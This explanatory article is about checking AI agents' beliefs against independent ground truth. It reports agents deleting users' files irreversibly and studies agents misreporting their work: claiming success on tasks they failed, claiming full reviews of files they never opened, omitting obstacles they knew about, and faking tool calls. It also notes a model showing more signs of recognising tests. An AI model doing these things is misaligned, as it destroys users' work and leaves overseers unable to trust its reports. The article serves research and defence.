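# Checking an AI agent's beliefs about its environment against independent ground truth

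## How an AI agent's picture of its environment goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, reads the results and chooses its next action, often with nobody watching each step. Agents write code, move files and pay invoices. Each action depends on the agent's beliefs about its environment, meaning the files, databases, accounts or web pages it works on. A belief here is anything about the environment that the agent states or relies on in its next action, and the word implies nothing about whether the agent has an inner life. Some of these beliefs are false. Checking them means comparing them, while the agent runs and before it acts, with ground truth, which is the actual state of the environment, read through a source that neither the agent nor an attacker can write to.

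In September 2026 a developer lost about 48,000 files because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acted on a false belief. The developer was using it to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One task was to rebuild a test copy of the project. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the instruction was to modify only the copy.

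The fullest account comes from Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The agent found that the project's existing script could not refresh the copy in place, so it wrote a script of its own to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk, and these led into the live project. The script left the junctions themselves standing, went through them, and deleted what lay on the other side. Its log counted 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the copy. The developer identified the other 48,218 as the live project. The losses reached into the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps a project's history, and there was no current copy on a remote server. The whole thing took 103 seconds. The agent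 did then alert the developer that it had broken something, but the script had already finished. (The figures are the developer's own, from a Reddit post since deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, and nobody has confirmed them independently.)

The false belief was that everything the script could reach under the copy's folder was part of the copy. The deletion relied on this belief, whether or not the agent ever stated it. Either of two simple checks would have exposed the error. The agent could have used Windows to look up where the junctions led, which was outside the copy. Or it could have compared the number of files on the deletion list with the number in the copy, and found that the list had over seven times as many. Either check had to come before the first deletion, because more than 500 files were deleted per second, too fast for a person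 to intervene partway through.

Other users lost files in similar ways that year. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that the agent had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup. The same month, a developer named Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB of data and a week's work while Claude was testing the safeguards in a clean-up script. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a collision between variables. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that in November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and returned from lunch to find a year of notes and the current syllabus gone. The cause of that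 deletion has not been disclosed. But the message Claude left, reproduced in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), shows that it also wrongly believed the files could not be restored. Baude restored them from Dropbox, whose version history the agent could not reach.

### The agent loop

An AI agent can be very wrong about what is on the computer it runs on because of how its loop works.

1. The user writes a prompt, and the software around the model adds a description of the available tools.
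2. The model produces a tool call. This is a piece of text, for instance a command to list the contents of a folder.
3. The surrounding software runs the command and captures whatever the tool prints. That output is the tool result.
4. The software appends the result to the context, the running text that the model works from at every turn.
5. The model reads the context and produces the next action, which is either another tool call (back to step 3) or an answer to the user.

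Only step 3 touches the environment, and the model takes no part in that step. The model works from text that some program printed about the disk earlier, along with its own earlier remarks and the user's requests. If a listing prints a junction the same way as a folder, nothing in the context distinguishes the two. If a colleague moves a file between two turns, the context does not change.

The surrounding software can also keep an execution trace, a record of every tool call and its result. A good trace is complete and holds only what the tools received and returned. The context also contains tool results, but it mixes them with the model's own assertions, and software often shortens it when it grows too long.

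*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as an observable claim by a model that is false relative to a reference world. That world is $W = (S, H, R)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $H$ is the history of actions and $R$ is the set of rules by which actions change states. A view function $V$ determines how much of the world the model observes, and a conflict policy $P$ determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. For an agent at a command line, $S$ is the real state of the filesystem and running processes, $H$ is the sequence of executed commands, and $V$ is the terminal output, about 30,000 to 60,000 characters of it in the paper's tests.

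This definition is useful because it judges what a model says against the world, not against the model's context. An agent can summarise its context perfectly and still be wrong. The definition is narrower than "belief" as used here, though, because it covers only what a model says when asked, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can also run a deletion script based on an assumption that nobody asked it about.

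### Four kinds of false belief

A confabulated belief has no observation behind it, as when an agent reports that all the tests passed but never ran them. *HalluWorld* tests for this with questions that the terminal history cannot answer, where the correct response is "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 did best of the thirteen models on the terminal questions, with an overall error rate of 5.9%, but it got 23.1% of the unanswerable ones wrong.

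An agent misreads its environment when it receives an observation and gets it wrong, as when a tool returns a balance of 500 and the agent continues with 5,000. Strong models now rarely misread a plainly displayed value (GPT-5.5 erred on 0.9% of such terminal questions). Presentation also matters. GPT-5.4-mini gave false answers 15.4% of the time when Liu and colleagues described small simulated maps as a structured list of objects, and 29.0% of the time when they drew the maps in text characters. The September deletion counts as a misreading if a listing had marked the junctions as junctions. If not, the agent filled a gap with an assumption, which is closer to confabulation.

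A belief can be correct when the agent forms it and later become out of date. For example, the agent reads that a file is unused, a colleague starts using it, and the agent then deletes it. The *HalluWorld* questions on stale memory cover a milder version, in which the newer value appears later in the terminal history but the model relies on the older one. More careful reading can prevent that error, but it can't help when the change never appeared in the context.

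A planted belief comes from an attacker. For example, a web page gives a false bank account number for a supplier, and the agent pays into that account. The agent is still doing the user's task and disobeys nobody, but it has accepted a lie as fact. *HalluWorld* has no live attacker, but it puts misleading notice boards into its simulated worlds. In chess, it can show a correct board beside a one-line description of the position that swaps two pieces. That swap raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%. Across the simulated worlds, models tended to rely on written notices over what they could observe directly. Gullibility may not fully explain the errors, since on one level Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher error rate with an *accurate* notice board (42.0%) than with none (28.4%).

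These percentages deserve some caution because GPT-5.4 both wrote the terminal questions and rated whether each had a clear answer, so some of the recorded errors may be faults in the questions. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since come out. The unevenness between skills will probably last longer than the specific percentages. A model that almost never misreads a value can still be poor at recognising that it has no value to read.

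### Three comparisons

Between the agent's claim and the moment of action lie several places where an error can enter. Suppose an agent is about to pay a bill and needs to know the balance of an account. Write $b$ for the balance the agent believes in, $t$ for the figure in the execution trace, $s_r$ for the real balance when the tool read it, and $s_a$ for the real balance when the payment goes out. The belief is sound, and soundly based, if

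$$b = t = s_r = s_a.$$

Each equals sign stands for a comparison that someone can make: the agent's claim with the trace, the trace with the environment's state, and the state when the agent read it with the state when the agent acted on it. Any one of these comparisons can show a mismatch while the other two match.

| What went wrong | Claim ($b$) | Trace ($t$) | Balance when read ($s_r$) | Balance at payment ($s_a$) | Comparison that exposes it |
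|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the tool result | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 | Claim against trace |
| The tool returns an old stored figure | 900 | 900 | 500 | 500 | Trace against state |
| Another payment clears in the meantime | 500 | 500 | 500 | 80 | State when read against state when acted on |

A confabulated balance would leave the trace column empty, and comparing the claim with the trace would expose that too.

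In the September case, two of the three comparisons would probably not have revealed the error. A claim to have deleted the old copy would have matched the delete command in the trace. According to the published accounts, the junctions were there all along, so nothing changed between reading and acting. The error was that the record represented one folder tree on the disk as two, which only a check of the disk itself could reveal.

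Comparing $b$ directly with $s_a$, without checking the steps between them, would expose the error in every row of the table, and for a bank balance it is often the best check. But many claims concern events that leave no mark on the environment. Inspecting a contract can't settle whether an agent read all of it before summarising it, though the trace might. A direct comparison also doesn't show where an error arose, and rereading can fix a misreading but not a tool that keeps returning an old figure. Finally, an agent that invents a balance and happens to be right passes the comparison, even though it may invent a wrong one next time.

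The planted bank account number is harder to detect. The agent's claim matches the trace, the trace matches the web page, and the page stays the same until the payment goes out. All three comparisons pass because they treat a page the attacker wrote as the true state. Whether a check catches the error therefore depends on which source it uses as ground truth.

### What makes a source independent

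Ground truth is easy to get in a benchmark. Liu and colleagues built or recorded their environments, so they could take the right answers from the simulator's state or from file hashes and directory listings. A company running an agent on its own systems has no complete record to check against, only several sources that each cover some of the facts. A source is fit to check the agent only if it meets three conditions.

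The agent must not be able to write to the source of ground truth. The local Git history in the September case was stored inside the project, so the script that destroyed the files damaged the history too. Baude's Dropbox history survived because Claude could not reach it. The count of 55,550 deletions is a less clear case because it comes from the log of a script the agent wrote. The count seems to have been accurate, but the bug that spoiled the deletion could as easily have spoiled the log.

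An attacker must also be unable to alter the source used as ground truth. For example, an agent can check a supplier's account number on a web page against last year's signed contract. A second web page may not be a reliable check, and an email confirming a new account number is not one if the attacker sent it.

The last condition, that the source must not fail for the same reason as the agent, is easier to overlook. Suppose the agent in September had first made a trial run that listed every file it was about to delete. If the trial run had walked the folders in the same way as the script, it too would have gone through the junctions. Every path on the list would have begun with the name of the copy's folder, so the list would have looked fine. The list would also have passed a rule that every path must stay inside the workspace, unless the rule first resolved each link to its real location.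 A count made the same way would have come to 55,550 on both sides.

Asking the model to think again has a similar limit, because it rereads the same text. In *HalluWorld*, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the terminal questions from 79.2% to 86.2%, but in the simulated worlds it also raised the model's error rate in working out the consequences of actions from 19.7% to 24.0%. A reviewer built on a related model gives some protection against a slip, but much less against a mistake that both models are prone to or a fact missing from what both of them read. In Guillemot's case, the agent had started a fresh copy of itself to review the deletion script, and the files disappeared during the safety test that followed. Any check should therefore have read-only access.

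## Measuring how often agents misreport what they have done

When an agent stops work, it usually tells the user whether it has finished the task. In a test environment this belief is easy to check, and researchers have counted how often it is wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the agent a task with a known correct outcome and let it run.
2. Record what the agent claims about the outcome.
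3. Query the environment state directly, for instance by reading the database, without going through the agent.
4. Count the runs in which the claim and the state disagree.

A false success is a run in which the agent reports that it has done the task but the environment state shows that it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of this. A crash or refusal would prompt someone to investigate, but here the customer has no reason to check until the refund fails to arrive.

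### False success on two benchmarks

Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and another program plays the customer. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, the benchmark compares the final environment state with the expected one. By that measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

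To find failures that agents had reported as successes, Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been processed" and "you're all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and similar phrases counted as admissions of failure. Advani classed the 616 failed runs with a claim and no admission as false successes, and the 753 with an admission and no claim as honest failures. The remaining 361 contained both kinds of phrase or neither.

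The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents write code to operate simulated personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs in the data always recorded "success" on finishing. Advani excluded those two designs and every run that ended without a status. The agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failed runs.

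| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as successes | Success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All of tau2-bench | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |
| AppWorld | 2,468 | 1,879 | 76% | 71% |

(Advani's text puts the retail figure at 48%. The last column follows from the published counts by simple arithmetic, and the AppWorld row includes the 589 runs that really did succeed.)

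Advani's headline figures are shares of failures. They describe how agents behave once something has gone wrong. But a person reading an agent's report doesn't yet know whether the run failed, and needs to know how often a report of success is false. If $p$ is the share of runs that succeed and $f$ is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, that figure is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

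On tau2-bench, $p$ is 0.825 and $f$ is 0.356, so 7% of success claims are false. False successes make up 6.2% of all runs, including those in which the agent admitted failure. The 7% figure assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and it excludes the 361 unclear cases. If all of those were also false claims, the figure would be about 11%.

The AppWorld figure is ten times higher mainly because the agents there were much worse at the tasks. They succeeded in fewer than a quarter of the runs that ended with a recorded status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old, so the 71% is weak evidence about current agents. It does show that the reliability of a success report depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. If an agent reports half of its failures as successes and succeeds on 95% of routine tasks, about 3% of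 its success reports on those tasks are false. If the same agent succeeds on 30% of hard tasks, 54% of its success reports on them are false. Agents may admit failure somewhat more often when a task is hard, since the share of AppWorld failures reported as successes fell from 88.2% at the easiest level to 70.1% at the hardest. But that drop is far too small to offset the extra failures.

On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as successes, the two Claude models between 30% and 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Advani read its reasoning in the false successes and found mostly arguments for why the action should have worked, with no new check of the environment. This is only one model, but it fits the general point that rereading the same text adds no new evidence.

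A second observer may help keep agents honest, which could explain the 3% in telecom. Telecom is the only one of the three domains in which the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check it, for example by seeing whether the phone works, so an agent that announces a repair may hear at once that nothing has changed. But the result doesn't prove this, because there were only 15 false successes in telecom and the domain differs from the other two in other ways. For instance, troubleshooting might simply end more often in a transfer to a human, which the phrase search counts as an admission of failure. Advani treats the effect of a second observer as a hypothesis to test in more environments, which seems right.

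The labels are also imperfect. Human annotators reviewed 200 of the failed runs and agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them, which is good for such a crude method. But the search classifies the closing message as a whole and does not check each claim against the database. If an agent issued the refund it mentions but forgot to cancel the order, the run counts as a false success because the final state is wrong and the message claims success, even though every sentence in the message is true. A run also counts as a false success if the agent truthfully reports doing what the customer asked but company policy forbade it. The count therefore measures how often a confident closing message accompanies a wrong outcome, and the number of agents that stated a falsehood could be lower.

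### A robot that recorded its own verdict

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) used language models to control a simulated one-armed robot in a two-room household. To end the task, the agent had to call a tool and state whether it believed it had succeeded, so the researchers didn't have to interpret its messages to find out. They then compared this stated belief with the positions of the objects in the simulator.

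One task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 did this every time, and Qwen3 Coder managed it in 80% of its runs. The other task was to swap the mug and the cube, which requires the robot to put one of them in a temporary spot. Claude again succeeded every time, though in only 16 runs. DeepSeek succeeded in 75.5% of 306 runs, Qwen in 66.2% of 320 and GPT-4.1 in 44.4% of 81.

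Every model that failed reported some of its failures as successes. DeepSeek reported success in every run, so its reports did not indicate whether it had succeeded. About 75 of its reports on the swap were false. In some failures, the model refused to start because it believed it had already done the task. Shaji and colleagues counted ten refusals in a row as a failure.

The model was wrong about the result even though it received accurate reports on individual steps. The robot had no camera images to misread because the simulator described the surroundings in text, and each tool reported whether its own action had worked. But the software kept no separate record of where everything was, so the model had to keep track of the household from its context.

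The robot's false beliefs could also affect later tasks. The system saved each finished task in a searchable memory, labelled with the robot's own verdict, so a later search could return a failed swap as an example of a successful one. Memory reduced the number of tool calls, but its effect on the success rate was inconclusive, and Qwen became slightly worse at swapping as its memory filled up. Shaji and colleagues suspect the wrongly labelled entries are to blame and suggest adding an external check on success before a memory is saved. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since they did not test memory with correct labels. The models are also from 2025, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran in heavily compressed versions, which can make a model worse. The check is still sensible, because an agent that learns from its own reports has no other way to find out that one of them was wrong.

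### Looking for false successes in the transcript

Outside a benchmark, there is often no expected end state to compare with. A common substitute is a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well judges detect false successes on tau2-bench.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A judge gives every run a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing therefore gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are.

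Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) each judged about 300 transcripts under five sets of instructions. All but three of the 25 combinations scored below 0.58. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the closing message. Telling the judges to work through a checklist or to go turn by turn did not help. Giving three of the judges the benchmark's specification of the task, including a list of the expected actions, did not help either. This is surprising, because a judge could in principle have checked the list against the tool calls in the transcript.

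Confident wording misled the judges. Advani compared their scores for false successes and honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, but the judges rated failure as much more likely when the agent admitted a problem. For the three judges that Advani examined most closely, the average gap was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and left GPT-4o close to guessing.

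Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers on how often each word or pair of words occurs in a run, giving more weight to those that occur in few runs. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. A small neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. One classifier took about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge.

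Because a phrase search produced the labels, a classifier might only have rediscovered the phrases. When Advani removed the thirty most useful features, the AUROC barely changed (0.940 to 0.939), and a classifier that never saw the closing message still reached 0.924. Both figures are well above 0.83. The 0.940 comes from an easier test, in which the same tasks appeared in training and testing, so a classifier can also score well by recognising tasks that agents tend to fail. The controls make it unlikely that the classifiers depend on a few trigger phrases, but they leave some doubt about what the classifiers did learn.

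Advani also calculated how useful the classifiers would be to a team of human reviewers. If the team reviews the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the best classifier finds 72% of the false successes, with a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 50%. The best judge finds 13% of the false successes, with a precision of 58%.

The 72% and the 13% are not comparable, however. In any set of runs,

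$$\text{flag rate} \times \text{precision} = \text{base rate} \times \text{recall},$$

where the base rate is the share of runs that are false successes and recall is the share of those that the check finds. For the classifier this gives a base rate of about 7%, the natural one. For the judge it gives about 45%, because Advani tested the judges on a sample with roughly equal numbers of false and real successes. In a sample of about 200 runs with 95 false successes, flagging a tenth means raising 20 alarms, so even a flawless judge would have found only 21% of them. The gap in AUROC, 0.83 against 0.64, is the fairer comparison. It still favours the classifier clearly, though stronger models than these five are now available as judges.

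The AppWorld results are even less informative about judges. Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier that sees only the sequence of calls to the apps, and at most 0.54 for the judges. But every run in this test was a failure, and the AUROC measured how well each method separated failures the agent reported as successes from failures it admitted. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was always "no", so a judge that answered correctly every time would have scored 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 is also less useful than it looks, because the status field already shows whether an agent claimed success on AppWorld.

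A classifier also needs training on each domain separately. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, had an AUROC of about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to 0.79–0.83. To label those examples correctly, a company must first check the environment state in a few hundred runs. Even then, the classifier only detects that a run resembles earlier false successes, without checking whether the refund exists. Because half its alarms are wrong, it suits a queue for human reviewers better than a system that blocks actions automatically. Advani recommends direct checks against the environment where the stakes are high.

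### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Reading a file does not change the environment, so evaluators should check the execution trace to see whether an agent has reviewed every file in a folder.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misreport their work. They tested twelve models that were recent in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, on five review tasks: auditing a billing service's security, checking whether a payments service was ready for release, reviewing infrastructure settings, vetting mathematical proofs and summarizing a software team's backlog. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context at once. No tools were broken and no files were hidden, so the agents could have done everything they were asked to do. Most of the models ran in their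 own developers' coding software.

A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line found nowhere else in the material, including through a search or a helper agent. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A judge then classified what the agent said in its report about the unopened files. This was much easier than the task Advani gave judges, because the judge received a list of the unopened files and only had to decide what the agent claimed.

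| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims a full review that did not happen or fails to mention that the review was incomplete. By this definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents also misled in different ways. Opus 5 produced misleading reports in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, and all of them claimed a full review. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it did not mention the missing files.

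If all 366 complete runs also claimed to be complete, then 409 of 775 claims of a full review were false, or 53%. That is far above the 7% on tau2-bench, but the claims are of a different kind and the tasks are much longer. Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding, with large sets of files and connected evidence, because simpler material did not reliably produce misreporting. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The percentages therefore show that current agents often misreport long and tedious work, but they would be a poor estimate of how often agents misreport everyday tasks.

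To find out whether the unread files mattered, the researchers planted defects in the material. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, though these admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot. Their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

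In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate parts of the review to helper agents or forbade it to delegate. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but it did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest, and the Claude models' reports on these were misleading more often. When a helper skips a file without saying so, the main agent may well have a false belief about what the helper did, which it passes on to the user.

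An audit like this can be no more reliable than the trace it uses. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. This is a reason to keep records that the agent cannot forge, such as signed ones.

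Evidence from real use is harder to turn into a rate. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 sessions with coding agents. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour it found. Because this is a share of episodes, readers can't use it to work out how many sessions contain a false report.

### Obstacles left out of the report

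About a third of the misleading reports in the file reviews did not falsely claim a full review, but failed to mention that the review was incomplete. Testing each statement in a report against the evidence would miss many of these, so the checker also needs a list of what the report should mention, such as unopened files, failed commands and skipped tests.

OpenAI found omissions of this kind in its new models in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which look for behaviour that the developer did not intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's safety report and makes clear that the models knew about these obstacles.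 So at least some false reports come from agents with correct beliefs about their environment, and better information would not fix those reports.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes all such measurements harder to interpret. If agents report more carefully when they suspect a test, misreporting rates in real use are higher than the measured ones.

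OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Instructions are easy to add and worth having, but they may not be enough. The prompts in the file-review study already included a request that the agents explain how they scoped their reviews, and four out of five incomplete reviews still ended in a misleading report.

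## Getting an agent to state beliefs that can be checked

Agents rarely record their beliefs as clearly as the "success" or "fail" that AppWorld required. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a language model has no separate, trackable variable for each belief. Its information about a file or a balance is spread over many internal numbers that also encode its intentions and instructions, so someone has to get a belief into writing before software can check it.

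### Where beliefs appear

A security review by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, defines belief as the agent's representation of the outside world, derived from what enters its context. Beliefs lead to a plan, the plan needs permission, and the action returns an observation that changes the beliefs. Shi and colleagues propose allowing an action only if trust in the beliefs and the plan sufficiently outweighs the harm the action could do. It is hard to put a number on trust in everything an agent believes. Checking the few beliefs that an action depends on is more practical, and those beliefs appear in three places:

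- **Statements** in messages and plans, such as "the account holds 900".
- **Tool calls**, which take things for granted. A payment of 400 assumes a balance of at least 400, whether or not the agent mentions the balance.
- **Notes**, meaning the summaries that replace a long context and the memories saved for later tasks.

Notes need particular care because they can remain after the evidence for them is gone. A summary may show an invoice as unpaid long after the list of payments has dropped out of the context. The household robot that saved failed swaps as successes had the same problem. An attacker can also plant false notes.

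### A record for each belief

Suppose an agent that handles invoices writes: "Invoice 117 is for 400 and the account holds 900. We haven't paid it yet, and the supplier will be annoyed if we wait until Monday." This message contains four beliefs, which fit a common format:

| Subject | Attribute | Value | Source | Time read | Confidence | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 117 | Amount due | 400 | Invoice file | 10:02 | Almost certain | Yes, by rereading the file |
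| Current account | Balance | 900 | Bank tool | 10:04 | Confirmed | Yes, by querying the bank |
| Invoice 117 | Paid | No | Inferred from the list of payments | 10:03 | Probable | In part, because it is an inference |
| Supplier | Reaction to waiting until Monday | Annoyed | None | None | Possible | No |

The confidence labels come from a seven-word scale that *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses for its agents. "Confirmed" means that the agent observed the fact this turn. "Almost certain" means that it observed the fact earlier and has seen nothing to contradict it since. "Probable" means that it inferred the fact from a strong pattern. The scale continues through "possible", "unlikely" and "doubtful" to "unknown", which means that there is no evidence.

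The third belief is an inference because no tool reported that the invoice was unpaid. The agent only saw no matching payment in a list, which may cover just the last 30 days or one account. Software can check what the list covers and search it again, but someone has to decide whether that is enough to conclude that the invoice is unpaid. The fourth belief is a prediction about a person, so there is nothing to query. Recording it is still useful because it shows that the agent has no evidence that it needs to hurry to pay.

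The surrounding software should fill in each claim's source and time from the execution trace, since labels a model attaches to its own claims can also be wrong. It should also ask the agent to state its beliefs in labelled fields instead of extracting them from prose. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) had language models play poker and compared the decision each model announced with the move it made. A program that searched the free text for phrases like "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the decisions it could read from Claude Haiku 4.5. When the model had to put its decision on a labelled line, the mismatch rate was 0.7%. Most of the apparent mismatches came from the program picking up moves the model had only considered.

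Tool calls need different treatment because they can depend on assumptions the agent hasn't stated. If the agent now calls the payment tool, it is assuming that the balance is at least 400, nobody has paid invoice 117, and the account number belongs to the supplier. The agent's message never mentioned the account number, which is the most dangerous thing to get wrong. A developer can list such assumptions once for each tool, and software can fill in the values from each call without querying the model. The software can then look for a record that supports each assumption. If it finds none, the agent is relying on something it may never have observed.

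Some philosophers would call these assumptions beliefs in the full sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's summary of the interpretationist view, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The checks don't depend on whether this view is correct.

### Belief inertia and Estimate-Verify-Update

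A written belief can still go out of date when the agent ignores what it sees. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in text simulators. An agent looking for a knife might read that there was a knife on the table and keep searching. In one simulator, ALFWorld, an agent trained on demonstrations ignored what it saw in this way in 77% of its failed runs, but in only 7% of its successful ones. For an agent without such training, the figures were 20% and 10%.

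To find out when the beliefs went wrong, the researchers asked the model yes-or-no questions at three moments in each of 100 cases of neglect. They measured how far it leaned towards the right answer, after subtracting any bias from the wording of the question. The agents had no strong view before acting. Once they had chosen an action, they wrongly expected a particular result, and the actual result barely changed this belief. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The failure to update is unsurprising, because they had selected cases in which the agent ignored the result. The more informative finding is that the agents held the wrong belief before the result arrived. Success rates rose markedly when the researchers added a description of the true state to the context, so the agents were often capable of the rest of the task.

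Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, adds three steps before the next action:

1. The agent writes down what it expected its last action to produce.
2. It compares this estimate with the tool's result and writes down whether they agree.
3. It rewrites its summary of the environment, which takes the place of the full history in the context.

The method helped every agent that Wang and colleagues tested. It raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points when they only prompted a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by 10.4 points when they trained small models to follow the steps. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek with ReAct, a standard design that alternates reasoning and action, improved from 47.6% to 49.8%. A 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning improved from 70.8% to 79.1%. In a separate comparison with a model of that size, the method increased output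 from 41 to 153 tokens per turn. But reasoning time per task fell by 24%, because the summary was shorter than the history it replaced and the agent needed fewer turns.

Telling DeepSeek to reflect several times gave a success rate of only 46.3%, although it used more reasoning tokens than Estimate-Verify-Update. Stating an explicit expectation may therefore help in a way that general reflection does not, though a difference of a few points on one model is weak evidence. The design also has a weakness, because according to the paper's formulas, the model already has the result in its context when it writes the estimate and could adjust the estimate to fit. Having the surrounding software collect the estimate before running the tool would be safer.

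### Separating beliefs from decisions

A plain summary can make a guess look like an observation. Agent-BRACE avoids this by labelling every claim, and it uses two models. The belief model takes the goal, its previous list of claims and the new observation, and writes an updated list, which may not include plans. The policy model then chooses an action based on the goal, the list and the latest observation. It isn't given the full history, so any information it has about earlier events must have come through the list. This makes the list more useful to a checker than a commentary that the agent could ignore.

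Singh and colleagues trained the belief model partly with a score for how well it kept its list up to date:

$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{new}}+N_{\text{missing}}}\times\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{stale}}}{N_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

The left-hand factor is the share of new facts that the model recorded in its list, and the right-hand factor is the share of claims in the list that the new observation has not made false. Suppose an observation contains four new facts and the model records three of them, but the observation also makes two of the list's ten claims false. The score is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The same formula could be used to test any agent's notes.

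In text adventure games, a 4-billion-parameter model with this design succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the same model trained to act directly on the full history. The figures for a 3-billion-parameter model were 72.8% and 58.3%. However, the larger model did better at cooking games without the design (75.5% against 69.0%). When Singh and colleagues allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", the larger model's average fell to 65.3%. Removing the two rewards for consistent and correct beliefs lowered the success rate by only 4 points, so success at a task is a weak sign that an agent's beliefs are true.

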